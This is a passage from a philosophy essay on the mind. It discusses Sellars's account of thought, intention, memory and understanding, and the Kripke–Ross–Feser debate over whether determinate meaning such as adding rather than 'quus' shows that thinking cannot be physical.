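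Jones also has no idea what thoughts are made of. Sellars allows that the theory could include a separate substance that does the inner speaking, and that early peoples may have had good reason to believe in one. Thoughts might equally turn out to be complex events in the cerebral cortex. The story therefore shows that someone can believe in private, inner thoughts without agreeing with Descartes, though it does not refute him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sellars's theory of thinking as "proto-functionalist", an early form of the view that a mental state's role makes it the kind of state it is. On that view, a brain event could be the thought that it will rain, just as a silver dollar could be the white king in a game of chess.

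Since Jones is offering a theory, he could be wrong. Researchers might find that nothing in the silent hunter's brain has parts that combine as words do. Jones would then have to limit his comparison with speech much further, but he could still claim that something in the silent hunter did what the other hunter's sentence seemed to do.

### Intention

At two o'clock the woman thinks "I shall call her at six." In later essays Sellars reserves "shall" for thoughts that express an intention, like this one, and uses "will" for predictions such as "I will catch a cold." When six o'clock comes, her thought becomes "I shall call her now", and she calls. As part of learning to use "shall", she acquired the tendency to do, other things being equal, what she thinks she shall now do. Her step from silent thought to action is therefore an exit move.

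Sellars calls the thought "I shall do it now" a *volition*. Ryle had ridiculed volitions, arguing that if an act is voluntary only because an act of will caused it, then that act of will, if it was voluntary too, needed another before it, and so on. Sellars can answer that a volition is a thought and not an action. The woman doesn't decide to have it, just as she doesn't decide to take it that there is a burglar in the next room.

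Sellars had more trouble with the logic of "shall". *The Castañeda–Sellars Correspondence, 1956–1967* (2023) contains objections that the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda sent him in 1956. One difficulty is that we want "I shall call her" to lead to "I shall find my phone", but a person who intends something doesn't necessarily intend everything that follows from it. For example, "I call her" entails "I call her or I insult her", but someone who intends to call her has no intention of doing one or the other.

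Brandom's notion of commitment helps here, because people are committed to many things that they have not thought of and would not list among their aims. In *Making It Explicit* he says that to form an intention is to acknowledge a *practical commitment*, a commitment to making something true, whereas a claim commits the speaker to something's already being true. He also treats some practical inferences as good just as they stand, such as "Only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open my umbrella." Many philosophers would add the premise "I want to stay dry", but Brandom thinks this sentence only puts into words what a person already shows by reasoning in that way. He also notes that an intention, unlike an ordinary claim, does not pass an entitlement to other people. When Ana said that the cloth was scarlet, Ben became entitled to say so on her word, but if she decides to buy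 the cloth, her decision does not give him a right to buy it.

The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a student of Wittgenstein, illustrated how intention differs from prediction in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he puts in his basket. If the man picks up margarine and the detective writes "butter", the record is wrong. But if the shopping list says "butter", the mistake is in what the man did, not in the list.

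Anscombe also proposed that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, when used to ask for a reason for acting. The shopper accepts that the question applies if he answers "To make a cake", or even "No particular reason", but rejects it if he says "I didn't know I was doing that." He must also know what he is doing without watching himself to find out, and in this he resembles Dick after his training.

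People can, however, make up their reasons afterwards. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When the experimenters asked why, they mentioned the knit or the weave, and nobody mentioned the position. Donald Davidson had already argued in 1963 that a person may have a reason for an act, and perform the act, and yet not perform it *for* that reason. To have acted for the reason, he thought, it must have been a cause of what she did. If we add this to Anscombe's test, we can say that a person, an animal or a machine intends to do something when:

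1. it has an inner state or produces a sign that does the job of "I shall do this", and not just of "This will happen";
2. this state tends to bring the action about at the right time, unless something interferes;
3. it adjusts its other plans to fit, by looking for means and dropping what is incompatible;
4. it can answer "Why?" with a reason, and the reasons it gives are generally the ones that moved it;
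5. it treats a failure to act as a mistake in what it did.

A thermostat tends to bring about a temperature of twenty degrees, but it meets none of the other conditions.

### Memory

Sellars and Brandom wrote much less about memory than about intention, but their ideas suggest how to treat it. When the woman says "I promised to call", she makes a claim about the past. A note in her diary or a reminder from her friend might entitle her to it. But if someone asks how she knows and she answers "I remember", she claims a different entitlement, which she has because she was there and has not forgotten. Other people can rely on this entitlement, as a court does when it hears a witness. On this view, to remember the promise is to be committed to its having happened and to be entitled to that commitment in this way.

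Sellars makes the surprising claim that a person can remember a fact he did not know at the time. Since Sellars requires Jones to know that his own reports of green things are reliable, Jones needs evidence from earlier occasions, including some when he was still learning to talk and knew nothing about green. Sellars replies that Jones need only know *now*, and so remember, what happened then. Similarly, a man might remember that his parents' first car was green, although he was too young to know this when he rode in it.

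What connects the man's present claim with the car? The philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher gave an answer in "Remembering" (1966). To remember a past event, they say, a person must have experienced it and must now represent it with reasonable accuracy. The experience must also have produced a lasting state in him that helps to produce the present representation. Philosophers call this state a *memory trace*.

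They need the trace to rule out cases like this one. A man sees a car crash and describes it to a friend. He is then in a crash himself, and a blow to the head wipes out his memory of the whole period. His friend tells him what he had said about the first crash, and after a while the man forgets that anyone told him. He saw the first crash, he can now describe it accurately, and his seeing it is among the causes of his description. Yet he plainly does not remember seeing it, because the experience led to his present description only through what his friend told him, not through anything it left in him.

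One can accept this and still explain memory through signs. The theory of seeing discussed above already has a causal part, since Ana is entitled to report the colour only if she responds reliably to colours in daylight. A trace can play the same role in reports of the past as good eyesight plays in reports of the present. If the woman has no trace of her promise, she isn't entitled to say "I remember", however sincerely she says it. But a trace is not enough by itself. A scar is a lasting effect of a fall but not a memory of it, because a scar does not represent anything. Martin and Deutscher require a representation, and the theory of signs offers an account of what makes something a representation.

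Their best-known example is harder to fit in. A painter paints a farmyard that he believes he has made up. His parents recognise it in detail as a farm that he saw once as a small child. Martin and Deutscher say that he remembers the farm, though he would deny it. If they are right, one can remember something without claiming anything about the past. It seems best to admit that "remember" covers both cases. The painter has retained the farm, but he cannot tell anyone that he saw it or defend the claim that he did, whereas the woman can do both with her promise. Memory of her kind requires that:

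1. the system represents a past event with reasonable accuracy;
2. it witnessed the event or took part in it;
3. the event left a lasting state in the system, and this state helps to produce the representation now;
4. the system puts the representation forward as a claim about its own past, distinguishes it from what it has been told or has worked out, and withdraws it when others show that it is false.

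The painter meets only the first three conditions, and the man with the head injury fails the third.

### Understanding

Understanding seems to be the most inward of the three, because people sometimes feel themselves suddenly understand. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (§§143–155), Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who writes down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while a pupil tries to find the rule. Suddenly the pupil says "Now I can go on!" Wittgenstein asks what happened in the pupil at that moment.

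Wittgenstein replies that any of several things could have happened. Perhaps the pupil was trying out formulas and, when the teacher wrote 19, the pupil hit on *n*² + *n* − 1, which the next number confirmed. Perhaps he noticed that the differences between the numbers were 4, 6, 8 and 10. He may have thought "That's easy" with a quick intake of breath, or thought nothing and simply written the next number, 41. None of these events is present in every case, so understanding cannot be any of them.

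None of them is sufficient either. The formula might occur to a pupil who has no idea how to use it. Wittgenstein advises against thinking of understanding as a mental process at all, even one hidden behind the formula. He suggests that we ask instead in what circumstances we say that somebody can go on. When the formula occurs to a pupil who has learned algebra and used such formulas before, that background gives him the right to say that he understands.

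Understanding the series is therefore an ability. Wittgenstein says that the grammar of "know" is closely related to that of "can". That understanding is an ability also explains why a person still understands chess while she is asleep, which she would not if understanding were an event like a pain. Sellars's inner episodes are consistent with this. Thinking of a formula is an episode, and Jones could posit it, but the pupil's grasp of the formula consists in what he can do with it.

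Wittgenstein says that we cannot set a limit on how far a pupil must continue a series before we can say that he understands it. A pupil learning to write the ordinary numbers may at first copy them, then write them on his own, with occasional slips or with the same mistake every time. Wittgenstein observes that there is no sharp line between random and systematic mistakes. Failure to continue is not always evidence against the pupil either. If he cries "Now I can go on!" but stops because the fire alarm rings, we can still say that he understood.

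We can say that a system understands a rule or a word when:

1. it continues correctly in cases that it has not met before, and does not merely repeat what it has copied;
2. it can tell correct steps from incorrect ones, in its own work and in other people's, and it corrects its mistakes;
3. it can use what it understands in reasoning, for example by saying what follows from it or what it rules out;
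4. its successes come from an ability that it keeps, and not from luck.

None of the conditions concerns what the system feels. A pocket calculator with the right program meets the first and last conditions for this series, but it cannot check whether a pupil has continued the series correctly or explain why the next number must be odd.

### Chisholm's letters to Sellars

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm thought that Sellars was wrong to explain thought through language, because the meaning of language depends on thought. In *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, he had already asked whether a theory of signs could refute Brentano's claim that only mental phenomena are about something. He wrote to Sellars about Jones in 1956, and the two published their letters in 1958.

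Chisholm agreed that both thoughts and sentences are about things, but he held that thoughts would still be about things without language, although they might be much cruder. Sentences would not be about anything if there were no thoughts. If there were no people and the mark "Hund" somehow appeared on a rock, it would not mean dog. He concluded that thought is the source of all intentionality. He also doubted that Jones's people could talk about meaning before they could talk about thoughts. He suggested that if they reflected a little on what they meant by "Dick's words mean that it is raining", they would see that they had been talking about Dick's thoughts.

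According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, many philosophers find it natural to think that words have content to the extent that speakers use them to convey the contents of their mental states.

Marras (2020), in *On Sellars' Linguistic Theory of Conceptual Activity*, explains that Sellars put speech before thought only in the order of conceiving, meaning that we understand what it is for a thought to be about rain by comparing it with a sentence about rain. Sellars accepted that thoughts come first in the order of being, since they cause speech. These claims are consistent, just as people could understand the pressure of a gas before they had heard of the molecules that cause it.

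So Sellars could agree that the mark on the rock means nothing and still deny that "means" is a word about thoughts. He points out that a statement can imply something without being shorthand for it. If someone says that "Es regnet" means that it is raining, she implies that Germans say it in roughly the circumstances in which English speakers say "It is raining". But she is classifying the German words by their function, not summarizing what causes people to say them. Similarly, she may imply that Germans who say "Es regnet" have thoughts, though her statement is not about those thoughts.

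Chisholm returned to the dispute much later in *The Primacy of the Intentional* (1984), where he says that the German word "Pferd" refers to horses because people use it to express thoughts about horses. He complains that philosophers who begin with language must treat the relation between "Pferd" and horses as impossible to explain further. He proposes choosing whichever approach yields the simpler set of concepts, and he tries to show how much one can do without any notion of inner speech.

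Chisholm starts from the idea that a believer attributes properties directly to himself, and that all his other beliefs about particular things are indirect. Suppose exactly one person lives across the street from Chisholm, and Chisholm directly attributes to himself the property of living across the street from just one person, who is married. He then indirectly attributes being married to his neighbour. More generally, a person *x* indirectly believes that *y* is *F* if *x* stands in some relation *R* to *y* and to nothing else, and *x* directly attributes to himself the property of standing in *R* to just one thing, which is *F*.

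One advantage of this definition concerns beliefs about oneself. Chisholm imagines a group of doctors wired to diagnostic instruments, whose results appear on a screen without names. A doctor points at one set of results and says "That person has a disorder", without realising the results are his own. He has attributed the disorder to himself only indirectly, so he would not say "I have a disorder".

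Chisholm's definitions are elegant, but he openly presupposes that people can grasp properties and attribute them to themselves. Sellars denied that anybody has this ability before learning a language, and he tried to explain how people get it. Chisholm's complaint about unexplained relations does not apply to Sellars, who does not think that meaning is a relation between a word and a thing. Sellars is therefore more useful for understanding how a creature without concepts could come to have them. Chisholm could reply that people have some concepts from the start, so nobody comes to have concepts in that way.

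The story of Jones cannot settle whether there were thoughts before there was speech. Sellars himself says only that the story is *compatible* with the idea that people acquire the ability to think as they learn to speak. One could accept everything Jones teaches about our concept of a thought and still believe that thoughts came first. To show that they did not, Sellars needs psychological nominalism, and the behaviour of animals and infants gives us a reason to doubt it.

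### Animals and infants

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog stands barking at the oak. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Anscombe likewise says that a cat stalking a bird can have an intention, though it cannot express it.

Experiments with scrub jays have made the case stronger. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson (1998) let the birds hide peanuts and wax worms in trays of sand. Jays prefer the worms, but these birds had learned that worms rot after a few days. When they came back after four hours, they searched mostly where they had hidden worms, but after 124 hours they searched mostly where they had hidden peanuts. The experimenters had removed the food, so the birds could not have been following its smell. The jays seem to have kept track of what they had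 hidden, where, and how long ago. They meet the first three conditions for memory, just as the painter does.

Karen Wynn (1992) showed five-month-old infants a hand putting a doll on a small stage. A screen then hid the doll, and the hand added a second one behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was only one doll, as if they had expected two. Other researchers have not always managed to repeat this result, but there is plenty of other evidence that infants have expectations about objects before they can talk about them.

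A defender of Sellars can reply that our descriptions of animals are more precise than anything in the animals. Davidson asked whether, if the oak is the oldest tree in sight, Malcolm's dog also believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. There seems to be no answer, because nothing the dog does would distinguish the two beliefs. A person who says "It went up the oak" can also deny that the oak is the oldest tree, or ask whether it is. Sellars later took a similar view in "Mental Events" (1981). He allowed that animals have inner representations that guide them much as maps would, but held that these lack anything corresponding to words such as "not" and "if".

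This view is sensible, but it means retreating from his 1956 claim that all awareness of facts is linguistic. If that claim were true, a jay could not be aware that it had hidden worms in the left-hand tray, which is hard to believe. It is still plausible that only language users have thoughts that they can offer as reasons and defend against objections. The conditions listed here describe states of that kind, so a creature that fails to meet them may still have a mind.

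### A language of thought

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody could learn a first language without already having a medium to think in. He says we learn a word by forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and testing it against examples. A child learning "red" must arrive at something like the hypothesis that a thing is "red" if and only if it is *R*, where *R* belongs to the medium she thinks in. She can't form this hypothesis unless *R* already picks out red things. Since the same is true of every other word, the medium must be at least as rich as any language she can learn, and she cannot have learned the medium itself.

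Wittgenstein criticised Saint Augustine for describing a child who learns to speak as if she had arrived in a foreign country already speaking another language. Fodor replied that Augustine was exactly right.

Fodor's argument closely resembles Sellars's regress of metalanguages, but Fodor concludes that the child has a language from birth, whereas Sellars concluded that she does not start from a rule or a hypothesis. So Fodor's argument depends on whether children learn their first words by testing hypotheses. People learn many things without doing so. A child who learns to ride a bicycle, for example, comes to turn the handlebars by the right amount for each angle of lean, but nobody supposes that she first had to form a hypothesis about angles.

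Fodor's view also has a consequence that few people have accepted. If people cannot learn new basic concepts, then everyone is born either with the concept of a carburettor or with simpler concepts that together define it. Fodor thought very few words have such definitions, and for a long time he was willing to say that most of our concepts are innate. Even if he is right, the mind need not be immaterial. He took the language of thought to be physically realised in the brain, and he compared it to machine code, which is physically realised in a computer's circuits.

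He is right that training cannot do everything. The child who learned "red" from balls and apples extends it to fire engines rather than to bananas, although apples and bananas are both fruit. Something unlearned must make her group things this way. It is enough that red things look alike to her, which does not require a word or a concept, since they also look alike to many animals that will never learn what "red" excludes.

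## Does the definiteness of meaning show that thought cannot be physical?

A child who learned "red" from balls and apples goes on to apply it to fire engines. What makes it true that she meant *red* all along, and not some other property that the balls and apples also had? Saul Kripke asked this kind of question about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and James Ross later used Kripke's example to argue that thinking is a non-physical activity. Ross's argument is probably the strongest of its kind, because it starts from the claim that people can add, which hardly anyone doubts.

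### Plus and quus

Suppose that a woman has never added a number as large as 57. (Most people have, but each of us has a largest number that we have added, and the argument works just as well with a higher one.) She works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that in the past she used "plus" to mean not addition but a different function, which Kripke calls *quus*:

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;
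- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

Plus and quus both give 5 for 2 and 3, and both give 112 for 56 and 56. For 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. All her past answers fit both functions, because she has only added smaller numbers. If she meant quus, she ought to answer 5 now in order to use the word as she did before.

The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what it was about her that made "plus" stand for addition when she said it. She may remember telling herself "I mean plus, not quus", but he can ask what she meant by those words. She may say that she learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them. He can reply that by "count" she may have meant *quount*, which is to count as usual unless one of the heaps has 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is "5". A mental picture doesn't help, since she could apply it in more than one way. Kripke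 says that even an omniscient God who knew all about her past behaviour and looked into her mind would find nothing there to settle which function she meant, so the problem is not just that people can't find out.

### Why dispositions do not settle it

One natural reply is that she meant plus because she was disposed to answer 125. If someone had asked her yesterday for 68 + 57, she would have said 125 and not 5.

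Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. We can define a relative of quus that differs from addition only for those numbers, and her dispositions fit that function as well as they fit addition. It doesn't help to say that she would give the right sum if she had a larger brain and a longer life, because nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would say. Kripke remarks that she might go mad. If we add that she would still use "plus" with its present meaning, we assume what we set out to explain.

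He also objects that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she forgets to carry when she is tired, and so writes 115 for 68 + 57. If "plus" stood for whatever function matched her dispositions, 115 would be the right answer for her when she was tired, and she could never get a sum wrong. Leaving out her mistakes doesn't help, because we have to know which function she means before we can tell which answers are mistakes. Her dispositions are a regularity in how she answers, but they don't set a norm for how she should answer.

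### Ross's argument

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argues that some thinking is definite in a way that no physical process can be. His critics and defenders usually set the argument out like this:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking includes adding, squaring and reasoning by *modus ponens*, the form of argument "If *p* then *q*; *p*; therefore *q*". Ross calls a process *determinate* if there is a fact about which of several competing functions or forms it has, whether or not earlier events cause it. His conclusion is about an activity, not a separate thing, so he is closer to Aristotle than to Descartes. He claims only that thinking is not *wholly* physical, so it may still need a physical medium, as speech needs sound.

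Ross defends the first premise by asking what valid reasoning requires. An argument is valid if no argument of the same form, including those nobody will ever think of, leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If there were no fact about whether someone had used *modus ponens* or some other form that sometimes leads from truth to falsehood, her reasoning would not be valid. Addition is similar. A person who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22. Ross therefore holds that the whole function is present each time someone adds, and that the function is not a list of answers. He imagines a device that goes to an address, picks up the answer in a sealed envelope and hands it over unopened. This device could produce the same answers as addition without adding.

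One can avoid the conclusion by saying that people never really add but only come close. Ross thinks this is far too much to give up, because it would mean that nobody does mathematics or logic. Anyone who denies that we add also needs a definite idea of what adding is, or else it is unclear what she is denying. The American philosopher Edward Feser, who has become the argument's main defender, adds in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013) that if nobody reasons validly, then nobody has a valid argument for that view. These are good reasons to accept the first premise, at least for arithmetic and logic.

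Ross supports the second premise by generalising from quus. Whatever a machine has done so far, at least two incompatible functions fit it equally well, since they may differ only in cases that the machine will never reach. One of his examples is a function that agrees with addition until a number reaches 10<sup>40</sup> years, longer than anyone expects the universe to last, and then gives an answer that is one too high. Running the machine for ever wouldn't settle which function it computes, because two functions can agree on all the even numbers and differ on the odd ones. Kripke's sceptic infers that there is no fact about whether the machine adds, but Ross infers that it only appears to add, because anything that really added would exclude quaddition.

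A result in the theory of computation seems to support him. On a simple view, a physical object runs a program if we can pair its states with the program's in the right order. CMS Notes' *Computing Machines and the Philosophy of Mind* explains that the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that, on this view, every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states. If so, a rock adds and quadds at once. But most people take this result as a reason to reject the simple view. The philosopher David Chalmers, for instance, requires that the object would also have gone through the right states if it had started differently or received other inputs. An ordinary rock does not meet this requirement for most programs.

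### What Feser adds

Kripke's example seems at first to count against Ross as much as for him. The sceptic found nothing in the woman's mind that settled what she meant, so her thoughts look as indefinite as a machine's outputs.

Feser replies that Kripke looked for meaning in the wrong part of the mind. Followers of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas distinguish the intellect from sensation and imagination. Nobody can form a mental picture of a 1,000-sided figure that differs from her picture of a 1,002-sided one, but she can understand the difference. Feser agrees that images are indefinite, and he counts them as bodily. He concludes that since images cannot settle whether someone means plus, concepts must, and that concepts are not images or anything else in the brain.

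Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition by "plus" is a unique kind of state, and called it "desperate" and "mysterious". The state would have to be finite, in a finite mind, and yet somehow cover infinitely many sums. Feser answers by distinguishing two kinds of sign. The word "plus" is a sound as well as a sign, so it could have meant something else. A concept, he says, is nothing but its meaning, so it needs no further interpretation. He argues that some signs must be like this, because if we had to interpret each sign by using another, we could never understand any of them.

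He holds that the argument applies to computers because they can malfunction. Suppose that a calculator has always given correct sums, and then displays 5 for 68 + 57. One person says that it has broken down, and another says that it has been quadding all along and still works perfectly. Feser, following Kripke, says that nothing in the calculator's physical properties shows who is right. We would have to ask its designers, and then the same question could be raised about what they meant. Kripke went on to use this point against the view that minds are like running programs. According to Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, he developed that argument only in unpublished lectures, which the philosopher Jeff Buechner later explained.

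In *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011), the philosopher Peter Dillard offered computer circuits as a counterexample, objecting that there is a definite difference between an "and" gate and an "or" gate. An "and" gate outputs a high voltage only if both its inputs are high. Feser replies that whether a circuit is an "and" gate or a broken gate of another sort depends on its designer. Electronics supports him, because if engineers let low voltage stand for "true", the same circuit becomes an "or" gate, whose output is "true" whenever at least one input is.

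### Oerter's objections

The physicist Robert Oerter debated Ross's argument with Feser on their blogs in 2013. Oerter imagined a woman called Hilda who can add, and argued that everything Ross says about machines applies to her too. For example, she has done only finitely many sums, and they all fit some version of quus. So Ross ought to conclude that Hilda can't add, although he says people can.

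Feser answered that this begs the question. To show from Ross's premises that a machine can't add, we must also assume that the machine is purely physical, which both sides accept. To show the same of Hilda, we would have to assume that she is purely physical, which is the point in dispute. Ross instead starts from the claim that Hilda does formal thinking and concludes that she is not purely physical.

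Feser is right that Ross does not contradict himself. But Hilda raises a fair question about how we know that *she* adds. We can observe only her behaviour and her answers, and Ross thinks that such evidence can never show that a machine adds. Dillard later complained, similarly, that Ross leaves us unable to know what anyone else is thinking. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, replies that knowing other minds is a problem for everybody, which seems true.

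Oerter also objected that Ross shows only that we can't *find out* which function a machine computes, not that there is no such function. Feser says this misses the point, because Ross's claim is about the machine itself. Similarly, a geometry teacher who says that no physical object is perfectly circular is making a claim about physical objects, not about how thoroughly she has searched.

But Oerter's objection is stronger than this answer allows. Ross says that for a machine to be fully determinate, every output of the function would have to occur, and that no machine can both do everything it does and do everything it might have done. It isn't clear why every output would have to occur. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, since its structure settles what would happen if someone dropped it. Likewise, apart from rare quantum effects, a calculator's circuits settle what it would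 display for any numbers someone could key in. If it would show 125 for 68 and 57, it does not compute quus, even if nobody ever enters those numbers. So the machine's performing only finitely many sums does not by itself support the second premise.

Kripke's objections to dispositions are stronger. A calculator with an eight-digit display shows an error message for longer sums, and a damaged one shows wrong answers. Each machine's physical state determines some function, including the error messages or wrong answers, but nothing in the circuits makes the wrong answers wrong, so we can't tell from the circuits alone what the machine ought to display.

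### From "does not show" to "does not mean"

Dillard's second article on Ross (2014) compares adding with cell division. In mitosis, a cell's nucleus divides into two with the same chromosomes. Dillard imagines "schmitosis", which matches mitosis for an enormous number of divisions but then produces different chromosomes. Every cell division so far could fit either process. Yet nobody concludes that there is no fact about whether cells undergo mitosis, or that mitosis isn't physical. Dillard suggests that meaning might be physical in the same way, even if we can't deduce it from lower-level physical facts.

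Feser replies that Dillard has confused being irreducible with being indeterminate. He accepts that mitosis is both irreducible and physical, as Aristotelians say of many things. He says the comparison fails because a cell doesn't *mean* anything by dividing. That is true, but it makes Ross's second premise harder to defend. Ross supported that premise by pointing out that any physical process fits more than one function. If this doesn't matter for cells, something else has to explain why it matters for thinking, and the obvious candidate is that one can think incorrectly.

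Correctness may not need a mind, however. If a chromosome goes to the wrong side of a dividing cell, biologists call it an error, though nobody designed the cell. Natural selection might likewise give a brain state something it is supposed to stand for. Feser uses an example of Putnam's to argue that selection is too coarse to settle exactly what the state stands for. Suppose a state of a dog's brain evolved to help the dog find meat. Vegetable protein that looked, smelled and tasted the same would satisfy and nourish the dog just as well. So nothing in the state's evolution makes it stand for meat rather than for edible things with a certain smell and taste. This seems right about the dog. But a person can read the label and say "So it isn't meat", and on an inferentialist account this ability is part of what gives her the concept that the dog lacks.

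The philosopher Scott Soames points out that Kripke's argument uses the word "determine" in two senses. In the first sense, physical facts determine what a person means if someone who knew those facts could deduce her meaning from them. In the second, they determine it if no two people could be alike in *all* physical respects and mean different things. The story of quus makes it plausible that the facts don't determine her meaning in the first sense. To deny that they do in the second, we would have to imagine two women who are alike down to the last atom, with the same history and the same neighbours, one of whom means plus while the other means quus. They would give the same answers, make the same slips and accept the same corrections, so it is hard to believe that they could mean different things.

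A defender of Ross could say that the second woman might lack an intellect and mean nothing, but the quus example gives no reason to think this is possible. Feser himself denies that there could be "zombies", creatures physically just like us but without minds. He may be consistent in this if he thinks that a living human body already includes an intellect. But someone who does not start with Aristotle's view of the body has no reason yet to accept that nothing physical can mean plus.

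### The answer from norms

Kripke took most seriously a solution he found in Wittgenstein. He called it "sceptical" because it grants that no fact about the woman makes her mean plus. It explains instead when other people may say that she does. If a grocer sees her answer "125" and not "5", and finds that her other answers usually agree with his, he may say that she means plus and trust her to work out her change.

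Dillard suggested that someone could take this way out, or a related one inspired by the American philosopher W. V. Quine. On the Quinean view, a speaker counts as adding if her answers don't provoke blank stares or rolled eyes. Feser has a good reply. Suppose someone argues that the sky must be blue, because either it is blue or 2 + 2 is 5, and 2 + 2 is not 5. Beginners in logic find this argument very odd, but it is valid. Many of the same people will accept the argument that it must be raining, because rain always makes the streets wet and the streets are wet. That argument is invalid, and would stay invalid even if every logician came to accept it. So people's reactions can't be what makes reasoning correct.

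On the account that comes from Sellars and Brandom, "plus" is determinate because 125 is the correct answer in the practice of adding, not because of a fact inside one person's head. Children learn the sums of single digits and a method for carrying, and their teachers correct them. Adults check a sum by doing it again, counting, or asking somebody else. When the tired woman writes 115, a colleague tells her that she forgot to carry, and she crosses it out. She offered 115 as a sum, so the norms for sums bind her, whatever she was disposed to write. Even if everyone got a long sum wrong, their answer would still be wrong by a method they all accept, and one person could show them by working through it on paper.

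The practice also includes general laws. Everyone who knows arithmetic accepts that adding one to a number adds one to the sum, or *x* + (*y* + 1) = (*x* + *y*) + 1. Quus breaks this law at 57. It gives 59 for 3 and 56, so it should give 60 for 3 and 57, but it gives 5. We can therefore reject quus without working out infinitely many sums.

This reply casts doubt on Ross's argument as well as on the sceptic's. A similar argument would be that every promise is binding, no movement of the air is binding, and so no promise is a movement of the air. This argument clearly fails, because a movement of the air can be binding when it is what someone says to a friend who is counting on her, even though it isn't binding *merely as* a movement of the air. In the same way, a brain process may be determinate as a step in a calculation even if it isn't determinate merely as a brain process. Ross would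 say that promises bind only because the people who make them have definite thoughts, but that is Chisholm's view of language again, and it needs its own argument.

### The doubt at a larger scale

The sceptic can now ask the same question about everybody. All people together have done only finitely many sums, so we can define a function that agrees with addition below some number larger than any that anyone has added or ever will add, and gives 5 otherwise. Everything that people have done fits this function too. The general laws don't help, because people may have meant "for all numbers below the limit" when they said "for all numbers". Corrections don't help either, because, as Feser points out, we can ask what a frown or a nod means just as we can ask what "plus" means. The American philosopher John Searle asked how we know that by "agreement" with the community we mean agreement and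 not *quagreement*.

Feser had already made a general version of this reply to Brian Leftow, a philosopher who suggested that a thought might get its definite content from the brain together with its surroundings. Feser treats the brain and its surroundings, which include the community, as one large machine. Even if the machine included the whole universe, he says, we could still ask whether its next answer was a correct sum or a malfunction.

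This is a strong objection to any attempt to build correctness out of facts about what groups of people do. A group's dispositions are finite and include mistakes, just as one person's are, so they can't determine what counts as correct either. The communal answer therefore fails if it is that "plus" means whatever most people are disposed to say.

Wittgenstein gave a different answer, that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation and that shows itself in what we call following the rule and going against it. Kripke's puzzle starts from Wittgenstein's remark in the *Philosophical Investigations* (§201) that no rule could settle what to do, because one could interpret any action as following it. Wittgenstein says in the same section that this is a misunderstanding. The sceptic treats each explanation of a rule as one more sign that needs interpreting, but someone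 who has learned to add does not interpret "plus" before she answers, just as the child in Sellars's account does not first read a rule for "red".

Feser agrees that interpretation has to stop somewhere. He thinks it stops at concepts that are nothing but their meaning, while a follower of Brandom thinks it stops at a practice that she describes from the start as one in which people get sums right or wrong. Neither derives meaning from facts described without it. Feser complains that Kripke calls his view mysterious only because Kripke expects someone to explain meaning in other terms. The complaint is fair, but a defender of norms can make it too. She can also explain more than Feser can about how a child comes to mean plus and how the child's teacher can tell. When Feser says that a concept is nothing but its meaning, he asserts that it is definite but doesn't explain how anyone came to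 have it.

Her answer depends on taking correctness as given. If norms turned out not to be physical, more of Ross's view would be true than his argument establishes.

The difference between the two views is clearest in a game. Ross says that without definite thought we could not even castle in chess, but "only 'simulate' it". To castle, a player moves the king two squares towards a rook and puts the rook on the square the king crossed. Suppose a chess program castles on a website. On Ross's view, nothing purely physical can realise a definite form, so the program has only simulated castling. On the norm-based view, it has castled, because the rules count its move as castling, and its opponent now has to attack a king on a different square. The program doesn't have to understand chess for this to be true, just as a calculator doesn't have to understand addition for its answer of 5 to be wrong.

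## Are norms themselves something beyond the physical world?

The tired woman who wrote 115 for 68 + 57 was wrong, because the norms of addition require 125. Suppose a physicist records everything that happens while she does the sum, from her neurons firing to the ink drying. The record includes the digits she wrote, but not the fact that she ought to have written different ones, since no physical theory uses the word "ought". If there is such a fact, it seems to be non-physical. Anyone who explains thought through norms to avoid an immaterial mind may then need immaterial norms instead, and it is not clear that this is an improvement.

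The German logician Gottlob Frege accepted something like this. In "The Thought" (1918) he argued that the thought that 68 + 57 is 125 belongs to a "third realm", neither physical nor mental, and was true before anybody thought it. This view makes it hard to explain how people with physical brains grasp such thoughts, and Frege said little about that.

### Sellars on "ought"

Sellars thought the difficulty came from treating "ought" as a word for describing things. In describing and explaining the world, he wrote in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, "science is the measure of all things" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But people also use sentences for other purposes. "I shall call her at six" expresses an intention, and nobody supposes that "shall" names something in the world. "Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man" (1962) treats norms similarly, as intentions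 that members of a community share. When a teacher says "You ought to carry the one", she expresses roughly the thought that we shall all carry the one in sums like this.

The teacher's statement is still an event with causes and effects. A scientist could explain why she made it, and why the pupil then carried the one, in terms of brains, sounds and years of schooling, without telling anyone what they ought to do. Sellars therefore held that one could in principle describe the whole world, including the people who say "ought", without using the word.

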